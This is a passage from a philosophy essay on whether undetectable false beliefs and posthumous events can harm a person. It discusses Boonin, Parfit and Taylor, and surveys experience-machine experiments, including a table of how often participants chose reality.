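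The historian's case avoids all of these difficulties. She exists when she holds her belief about the letter, and the belief's accuracy depends on something that happened before she was born. If she is wrong, she is already wrong while she holds the belief, and nothing that happens later can change that. Her error therefore doesn't depend on an open future or require a later event to affect the past.

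### Partridge and Taylor against posthumous harm

Ernest Partridge denies that events after a person's death can have that person as a victim. In a 1981 passage that *The interests of the dead* quotes, he says that nothing happens to the dead and that no later event can alter any instant of a completed life. He calls phrases such as "harm to" the dead senseless because the preposition has no object. Pitcher could agree that no instant of the life changes, because on his account the person was already harmed before death.

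Partridge nevertheless thinks that people can wrong the dead. Hauskeller agrees. He compares wronging someone to remembering her, which does not require her to be there, and harming someone to kicking or kissing her, which does. He thinks the living can also be wronged without being harmed, as he would be if his wife deceived him and he never found out. On Hauskeller's view, a surgeon who secretly gave the historian the wrong name after she had paid for the right one would wrong her without harming her. If she chose F herself, she would be neither wronged nor harmed.

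James Stacey Taylor's *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (2012) defends Epicurus in more detail. According to Olick's review, Taylor accepts that later events can make some descriptions of a dead person true. For example, it may emerge after a man's death that he was a murderer. But Taylor thinks harm is different, because harming someone means causing her to be worse off, and an event after her death could do that only through backward causation.

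Heathwood thinks that Pitcher's side can answer this. The answer assumes that a person with a frustrated desire is worse off for that reason alone, even if they feel nothing. Burying a man who wanted cremation makes it true that his desire was frustrated, and it follows that he was worse off while he had it. Neither step involves a cause. This reply seems right, but it depends on its opening assumption, which Taylor, as a hedonist, rejects. The dispute about causes therefore depends on the experience requirement again.

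### Boonin's defence

Boonin's book *Dead Wrong* (2019) tries to establish the assumption. Chan (2023), in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, lays out the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. One person can harm another without the victim's feeling any effect.
2. If so, frustrating a person's desire harms that person.
3. If frustrating a person's desire harms that person, an act can harm someone even if it takes place after the victim's death.
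4. So an act can harm someone even after the victim's death.

Boonin's example for the opening premise is a couple, Bob and Carol, who have agreed to be faithful to each other. Carol has a secret affair that never affects Bob's experience. This last condition matters because a victim who knows nothing of an event may still feel its effects, as *Posthumous Repugnancy* (Kultgen, 2022) notes about an example of Feinberg's. A shopkeeper may never hear the slander about her shop, but she will notice that customers stay away. Boonin's example rules out such effects, as does the historian's case.

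The second premise matters most to the historian. Timmerman (2022), in his review *David Boonin*, says that Boonin thinks Carol harms Bob by frustrating his desire, and that Boonin considers and rejects other explanations, including that she causes him to have false beliefs. So Boonin's theory doesn't support the idea that false belief is bad for people in general. It may still help the historian, because she wants to be right and F would frustrate that desire, but it doesn't help someone who is wrong about the letter and doesn't care.

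Boonin compares desires with beliefs to explain how later events can frustrate earlier desires. As Chan describes it, future events satisfy a desire about the future in the way that they make a belief about the future true. In *Dead Wrong* (2019), Boonin gives the example of Chris, a fan whose January 2018 desire about that year's World Series is frustrated when the Red Sox beat the Dodgers in October. This comparison relies only on the fact that events outside a person's mind can make her beliefs true or false. It does not assume that having true beliefs is good, so using Boonin to defend the historian need not be circular, though it may look circular because he explains posthumous desires in terms of true and false beliefs.

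Desires that change are a harder problem for Boonin. Suppose Chris spends years wanting to hear rock music on his fiftieth birthday, but his taste changes the week before and he wants easy listening instead. Playing easy listening frustrates his old desire, yet it would be strange to say that this harms him. The dead no longer have any desires, so if people may ignore desires that someone no longer has, it seems they may also ignore what the dead wanted while alive.

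Boonin answers that many desires are conditional: we want something only if we will still want it when the time comes. Chris probably wanted rock music in this way, so when he stops wanting it, the desire is cancelled rather than frustrated. Alice's desire about her ashes was unconditional, since she knew she would have no desires by then. If Chris's old desire was unconditional too, Boonin accepts that easy listening harms him in one sense, because his desires over his whole life are less fully satisfied, but it makes the rest of his life go better.

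Asker thinks this misses part of the worry. Many people feel that the frustration of Chris's old desire does not harm him at all, because he changed his mind. Asker proposes ignoring desires that a person has abandoned but counting those she lost involuntarily, for example by dying, so Alice's desire still counts. Heathwood doubts that this is quite enough. If a child's wish to spend his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster disappears because he hits his head, it still seems that nobody needs to arrange the ride.

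The historian's operation erases her memory of the choice but not her wish to be right about the letter. She still has that wish when she holds the belief, so even a theory that counts only present desires can count it. The problem would arise only if the surgeon also removed her interest in the letter. Asker's distinction suggests that being right would still matter then, because she would not have changed her mind, while Heathwood's roller coaster example suggests that it would not matter.

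Timmerman admires Boonin's book but thinks its central argument will mostly persuade people who already believe that frustrated desires are bad for those who have them. Chan is more optimistic, pointing out that someone who rejects Boonin's account of desire might still think honest relationships are good in themselves, and could therefore reach a similar conclusion about the dead. Both assessments seem fair. Chan shows that there are several ways to argue for posthumous harm, but a hedonist has no reason to accept any of these arguments.

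### A satisfied preference need not be a benefit

The historian does not need Boonin to be right, because a preference can be satisfied without doing the person any good. In the standard example, from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit 1984), Parfit wants a stranger to recover, and the stranger does, but Parfit never hears of it. He uses the case to argue against the theory that fulfilling any desire makes a person's life go better.

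The argument at the start of this section is only about what people want, so it would hold even if Partridge and Taylor were right that nothing after death can harm anyone. Taylor himself accepts that people can have wants about what happens after they die. He says that the failure of a person's project after her death is not a harm *to* her, since it doesn't affect her experience, but is a harm *for* her, because it thwarts something she valued independently of her own well-being. This distinction matters here, though Olick suspects it makes no difference, because it allows a hedonist about well-being to admit that people care about things they will never experience.

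People ordinarily seem to think they can care about what happens after their deaths even if it can't benefit or harm them. Heathwood has the impression that most people deny that anything after their deaths could do either. Presumably many of them still make wills and don't feel that they are contradicting themselves.

Luper (2004), in *Posthumous harm*, disagrees about what would follow if posthumous events were harmless to us. He says it would then be irrational to care how our reputations or projects fare after we die. This inference assumes that a person can rationally care only about what is good or bad for her, and Ruth is as much a counterexample to that assumption as the anonymous donor was. The inference is more plausible for reputation, because it is hard to see what a good name is worth if it benefits neither its owner nor anyone else. The same doubt applies to the historian's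 accurate belief.

### Where the comparison fits and where it does not

Writers on death usually argue in the other direction. They start with living people who never discover a deception and conclude that death should make no difference either. Parfit does this with a parent who tries to give his children a good start in life. His mistakes ruin their lives, but he is in exile and never hears of it. On what Parfit calls the Success Theory, this makes the parent's life go worse, because he wanted to be a successful parent. Parfit says the theory should give the same answer if the children's lives go wrong only after the parent has died, because "all that my death does is to ensure that I will never know this".

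If someone's only reason for believing that people can be harmed after death were cases like this, it would be circular to use that belief to prove that undetected error matters. The historian avoids this by starting from wills and funeral wishes, which people understood long before philosophers compared them with deception.

The two kinds of case also differ in ways that could weaken the comparison. After Ruth's death, nobody is left to be deceived by her worthless will, whereas the historian would go on being wrong, perhaps for decades. This difference mostly helps the historian, because the lack of a victim was the main obstacle to saying that Alice is harmed. But the historian, unlike the dead, will also be alive to spend the £100.

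Another difference is that somebody can usually check what happens after a death. Ruth's son will know whether anyone looks after him, and a court can examine her will. But wishes about the future can make sense without these possible witnesses, though a critic might disagree. Suppose Ted climbs the mountain alone with the ashes and dies on the way down before he can tell anyone whether he scattered them. The wind has removed every trace. Alice's wish still makes sense after Ted's death, just as the historian's did after the last handwriting laboratory closed.

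The most important difference is that Ruth wants only the world to be a certain way, while the historian wants her own mind to match the world. This makes it easier to count accuracy as part of the historian's life, which matters to anyone who hopes to show that T would benefit her as well as give her what she wants. Parfit's Success Theory counts only desires about one's own life, so it excludes his wish for the stranger's recovery. But it includes his desire not to be deceived, and on this theory his life is worse if someone deceives him, even if he never knows. Boonin similarly concludes that only desires for things relevant to the person's life count, and what a historian believes about a question she studied for years is surely relevant to hers.

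The desire for accuracy passes even a test designed to exclude posthumous harm. The philosopher Mark Overvold, whom Heathwood discusses, proposed that a desire bears on someone's welfare only if its object could occur only while she exists. Ashes can land on a mountain without Alice, and a trust can pay for nursing without Ruth, but the historian cannot have a true belief unless she exists. Overvold's test therefore allows her wish to be right about the letter to affect her welfare, although it excludes nearly everything that people put in their wills.

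A critic can still say that part of the historian's wish, that her belief match the facts, concerns something outside her. Parfit describes what philosophers call a Cambridge change, in which a thing changes only in the sense that new statements become true of it. If Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where somebody later cut a cheek, but nothing has happened to Confucius. Perhaps the truth of the historian's belief is likewise no part of her. The comparison seems too harsh, because the belief is hers and is about the letter, while nothing in Confucius was about Parfit. But it shows why someone like Kagan will not be satisfied.

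Ruth's choice is also easier to accept than the historian's, because everyone can see why it matters that her son should be fed and cared for, and this makes £100 look like a small price. The comparison with wills does not show how much it is worth to be right about a letter.

### A theory refuted after its author's death

A person's wishes can concern both accuracy and what happens after her death. Suppose a geologist spends her career arguing that a volcano formed a certain crater. She dies convinced of it, and twenty years later drilling shows that a meteorite formed the crater. Her wish to be right was already unfulfilled while she was alive, but her wish that later geologists accept her theory failed only after her death.

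Heathwood describes a case that looks similar, in which the actor Christopher Walken dies believing that the director Quentin Tarantino will win an Oscar the following year, and Tarantino doesn't. If false beliefs are bad for people, Walken's life contained one more bad thing than it would have if Tarantino had won. Here the later event makes the belief false, whereas the geologist's theory was false before the drilling. The crater was already millions of years old, and she was mistaken about it for as long as she believed in the volcano. The drilling only let other people find out. Her wish for acceptance is what resembles Alice's wish about her ashes, because it depended on what people did after she died.

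The two wishes can also conflict. If the geologist learned before her death that her theory was either true but would be ridiculed, or false but would enter the textbooks, she might hope it was true, even though she would not live to see either reception. That hope would be understandable, and it would mean she cared more about being right than about her reputation. Many scientists would probably say they would hope for the same, though answering a hypothetical question requires no sacrifice.

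We could learn more from a choice that required her to give something up. Suppose she is dying and can afford only one of two tests. The quick test is right 80% of the time and will give its result tomorrow, to her alone. The slow test will settle the matter for everybody, but not until a year after her death. The slow test cannot make any of her own beliefs more accurate, so if she pays for it, she wants other people to know the truth, much as Ruth wants her son to be looked after. She has no time left to publish or use the quick test's result, so if she pays for that test, she wants to be right herself, even though she will die without learning whether its result was correct.

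## What people choose when they could not tell the difference

Nozick expected people to refuse the experience machine, and he took this to show that they value contact with reality. For decades most philosophers agreed on both points without asking anyone outside the profession. Since about 2010, experimenters have put the choice to students, online workers and philosophers. Most people refuse the machine as Nozick describes it, but their answers change substantially when the story is altered.

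### Waking up in the machine

Felipe De Brigard reversed the experience machine scenario in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked 72 American undergraduates, in three groups of 24, to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine. In the wording quoted in the blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022), the staff apologise for connecting the wrong person and say the participant can either stay and have her memory of the conversation removed or go back to her real life.

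The first group was told nothing about their real life, and 54% chose to return to it. The second group was told that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) reports that 87% of them preferred to stay in the machine. The third group was told that they were really millionaires in Monaco, and only half wanted to leave.

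De Brigard explains these answers by status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are even when a change would probably turn out better. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* describes a standard demonstration in which people choosing between imaginary investments picked an option more often if the experimenters labelled it the status quo. The same bias could keep people from entering the machine in Nozick's story, where the status quo is reality, and from leaving it in De Brigard's, where the status quo is the machine. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still favours this explanation and adds risk aversion, which would also discourage people from leaving for a life they know nothing about.

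The Monaco group is his best evidence. Half of them chose to stay in the machine even though their real life would have been luxurious, so neither a love of pleasure nor a love of reality explains their choice. But they need not have stayed because of a bias. In a 2011 criticism of the study, Basil Smith pointed out that anyone who leaves the machine has to start again among strangers. Someone who stays because she would miss her friends is not obviously irrational, even if those friends turn out to be simulations.

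The groups were also small. In a group of 24, 54% is 13 people and 50% is 12, so the results for the unknown life and the millionaire's life differ by one person. In a group that size, an observed 50% is compatible with a true figure from about 30% to 70%. The results roughly hold up in a larger test, though. Dan Weijers (2014) reports in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* that 59% of a further group chose to stay when De Brigard stressed that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, and that Smith got 71% from a more varied sample in two countries.

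Status quo bias can't explain the historian's preference for T. She has no opinion about who wrote the letter and will wake up with a new belief whichever option she takes, so neither option preserves the status quo. De Brigard's choice also differs from hers because only the people who stay forget the choice. Those who leave will know that their past was an illusion, and some participants may have chosen to stay to avoid living with that knowledge.

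### Choosing for Boris

Weijers wanted a version that favoured neither side. In August 2012 he gave questionnaires to first-year philosophy and marketing students, each of whom read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original story, 66 (84%) preferred reality. Weijers also asked for their reasons, and Lorenzo Buscicchi reports in his review for the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that about a third of those who refused the machine relied on something the story rules out, such as the machine breaking down. Another 9% thought it would be depressing to come out every two years.

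The version meant to remove these distractions is about a stranger called Boris, who has just found out that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He now has to settle in one or the other for good, and he will forget the choice and believe he is in reality either way. Weijers asked what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on anyone else, and 54.5% chose the machine. (Rowland gives the sample as 82, but the percentage fits the 77 that Weijers mentions in a note, of whom 42 would have chosen the machine.)

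Boris's story changes several things at once, although people often cite this result as evidence of status quo bias. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, divides the 40-percentage-point gap between the two stories into three steps. Removing irrelevant factors accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and giving the stranger a past divided between machine and reality for the last 12. Only the last step directly tests attachment to the status quo. In a 2011 run, 75 of 124 students (60%) chose the machine for a Boris with a divided past, compared with 45 of 93 (48%) for a Boris who had simply received an offer. A one-tailed test gave a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence that the wording matters a great deal is therefore fair, but the evidence that status quo bias is the main reason is weaker.

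### Pills and philosophers

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared a short version of Nozick's machine with pills, which are more familiar than a tank and electrodes. They found that 29% of people would accept the machine, 53% would take a pill that produces pleasant experiences, and 89% would take a pill that improves a person's overall functioning.

These figures suggest that people have little objection to artificial help as such. It is harder to tell from them whether people value contact with reality. Buscicchi points out that the experience pill changes how a person feels without changing what she perceives, so someone who takes it may be happier than her circumstances warrant but can still be right about them. People may be more willing to take the pill than to enter an experience machine because they mind being cut off from the world, or only because they dislike the thought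 of a tank.

Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, reports evidence that philosophers are no better than other people at ignoring irrelevant details in the thought experiment. Earlier studies had found that some people who refuse the experience machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Löhr gave several versions of the story to philosophers and to people without philosophical training, and according to Buscicchi's summary, the philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had ignored or embellished some part of the story. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son", although the question concerned only what would be good for the person choosing.

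Philosophers' reactions to the historian's case may be unreliable for the same reason. A reader who says she would take T may be imagining that the £100 looks suspicious on a bank statement, or that an old colleague turns up with a photograph of the letter.

### When reality costs nothing

Rowland objects that the students who sent Boris to the machine may still have valued reality but thought that a great deal of pleasure was worth more. De Brigard's results fit this suggestion, since far more people preferred the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco.

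To test it, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life, and gave it to 81 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. As before, Boris would forget his choice and believe he was in reality. This time 73 people (90%) chose the real life for him. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

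Buscicchi thinks the design is badly flawed, because it offered no way to say that the two lives were equally good. He also raises what he calls the freebie problem. Someone who is 95% sure that only experience matters still thinks there is a 5% chance that reality is worth something. Boris loses nothing if she chooses reality for him, so she should choose it just in case. Nearly everyone who has any doubt about hedonism should therefore give the same answer, however little they value reality.

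Rowland had asked the participants to explain their choices, and their explanations partly answer the objection. Only one of the 73 said that it made no difference which life Boris chose, and most said roughly that reality matters in itself. People are not always good at identifying their own reasons, but these answers don't sound like those of hedonists who chose as they did just in case it mattered. They still don't show how much the participants would have given up. The historian's case helps with that question because T costs £100.

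Weijers has since tried to measure how much of people's preference for reality is a preference for being with other people. In unpublished surveys on Mechanical Turk, he offered participants a permanent place in a machine that was much more enjoyable than ordinary life and simulated their favourite people. Of 140 participants, 42% said that accepting would be best for them. When he told another 101 that all their friends and family had already moved into machines of their own, 68% said so. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) asks how many of the remaining 32% valued reality itself, since some may have wanted the chance to make new friends or stay in a familiar place.

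The shares choosing reality in these experiments vary widely:

| What the participants chose between | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life or Nozick's machine (Weijers, 2014) | 79 students | 84% |
| Reality or a more enjoyable machine, for Boris (Weijers, 2014) | 77 students | 45% |
| Reality or an equally happy machine, for Boris (Rowland) | 81 online workers | 90% |
| Ordinary life or a more enjoyable machine (Weijers, 2018) | 140 online workers | 58% |
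| The same, with friends and family already in machines (Weijers, 2018) | 101 online workers | 32% |
| Leaving the machine for an unknown life (De Brigard) | 24 students | 54% |
| Leaving the machine for prison (De Brigard) | 24 students | 13% |
| Leaving the machine for Monaco (De Brigard) | 24 students | 50% |

The samples and wordings differ too much for exact comparisons, but people choose reality most often when they lose no happiness by doing so, and much less often when it means prison or losing everyone they know. This is roughly what we would expect if many people value reality but will trade it for other things.

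### A choice about belief alone

None of this separates accuracy from the other things a machine takes away. Kelly Inglis (2021) described machines that give every sentient being constant pure pleasure without simulating any world, and asked participants at a Chinese university whether this would be a good future to aim for. Only 5.3% said yes. These machines don't make anyone believe in a false world, so deception can't explain why so few said yes.

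A test of whether people value accuracy for its own sake would need a story like the historian's, in which the participant's two possible futures differ only in whether one belief is true and in what she gives up for it. She would have to know that she will forget the choice, and she would need the option of saying that she doesn't mind which future she gets. Wrenn's two oracles come close to this design.

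Experimenters could then vary the price. If 90% of people chose the true belief when it was free but only 5% would pay £1 for it, they would seem to value accuracy about as little as Wrenn thinks it is worth. If half would still pay £100, many people would agree with the historian.

The experiments with machines and pills did not offer this choice. Rowland's came nearest, since Boris forgets what he chose and is equally happy either way. But if he chooses reality, he gets real relationships and achievements as well as true beliefs. *What You Don't Know May Hurt You: A Revealed Preferences Approach* (2023), a later paper by Gonzalo Arrieta and Lukas Bolte, cites Rowland's article and has a title that bears more directly on the question. Economists who study revealed preferences infer what people want from their choices, which suits this question better than asking for advice about Boris.

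Running the test with real money would be difficult, because experimenters can't erase participants' memories. They could sell participants a more reliable source of answers and never reveal which answers were right. But someone who buys an 80% reliable answer will feel surer of it than someone who buys a 70% reliable one, and may be paying for that feeling. Experimenters could instead ask each participant to choose a true or false belief for a stranger who would not know about the choice. But many people would refuse the false one simply because they think it is wrong to deceive someone.

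An experiment might rely partly on ordinary forgetting instead of a surgeon. Participants could make dozens of small choices between receiving a true answer and receiving a false one with a bonus, then get the answers a year later, when they no longer remembered which they had picked. But researchers who deceive people are normally expected to tell them the truth afterwards. Participants who knew this would expect to discover the errors eventually, so the experiment would no longer test how people choose when errors are undetectable.

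### Why curiosity does not settle the matter

People often want information that they can't use, which might be evidence that they value truth for its own sake. *Ignorance is Bliss* (2021) reports an experiment in which participants could learn the outcome of a lottery they had passed up, when it was too late to change their minds. Among those who were not averse to regret, 569 of 609 (93%) chose to learn it. Participants had partners, and 97% of those who expected their partner to look did so themselves, compared with 68% of those who expected their partner not to. The paper suggests that some participants chose not to look to avoid harming their partner.

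Useless information can still be pleasant or painful to receive. Someone who looks up the lottery result may feel relieved, annoyed or pleased to have the matter closed, and a person prone to regret has a reason not to look. The Bennett School (2021), a public policy school at Cambridge, describes information avoidance as widespread. A diner who looks away from the calorie count on a menu may be protecting her enjoyment of the meal, so her choice is little evidence of whether she would accept a false count in place of a true one.

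The participants in the lottery experiment got both a true answer and the feeling of having an answer. A false report they believed would have given them the same feeling. They would have chosen to look whether they wanted the truth or only the feeling, so we can't tell from their choice which they wanted.

A preference for reliable sources among curious people would be weak evidence that they value accuracy for its own sake, because an answer from a source they distrust will not satisfy their curiosity. Even someone who only wants to end an annoying uncertainty has a reason to insist on the truth as long as she knows where her answers come from. She loses that reason only when she will forget the source, as the historian will.

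### What a survey cannot settle

A well-designed survey could show that people prefer true beliefs to undetectably false ones, how much they would pay for the true ones, and how easily rewording the questions changes their answers, but not that the preference is consistent or reasonable.

When different groups give different answers to different stories, no one has necessarily contradicted herself, since each person may have answered only one question. Löhr's study tells us more about consistency because the same people judged several versions. Weijers describes another kind of conflict, from his own conversations. When he asks people whether an event can make their lives worse if they never experience any effect of it, they answer confidently. When he then asks about an insult behind their backs that never affects them, they often contradict their first answer. They have to give up either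 the principle or their judgement about the insult, but the conflict doesn't show which. The historian may have no such conflict, and the only way to find out is to look at her other preferences, not at what most people say.

Most people's preference for reality doesn't show that everyone should share it. Buscicchi compares it to wealth, which most people value, though someone who doesn't isn't necessarily making a mistake. He thinks the better argument from Nozick's machine is an inference to the best explanation, that reality matters to so many people because it really is valuable. The experiments weaken that argument by supplying other explanations, including status quo bias and disbelief in the story. Better experiments might rule those out, but they wouldn't rule out Wrenn's suggestion that people learn to care about truth because it is usually useful.

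Opinions about machines may also change with technology. In Weijers's sample of 140, each extra point of interest in virtual reality, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about 37% lower odds of refusing the machine. He warned that he had tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number, and this one was not significant in his other sample. But Buscicchi thinks it plausible that most people may stop choosing reality as virtual reality becomes more familiar. If they did, it would be strange to conclude that accurate belief had become less valuable.
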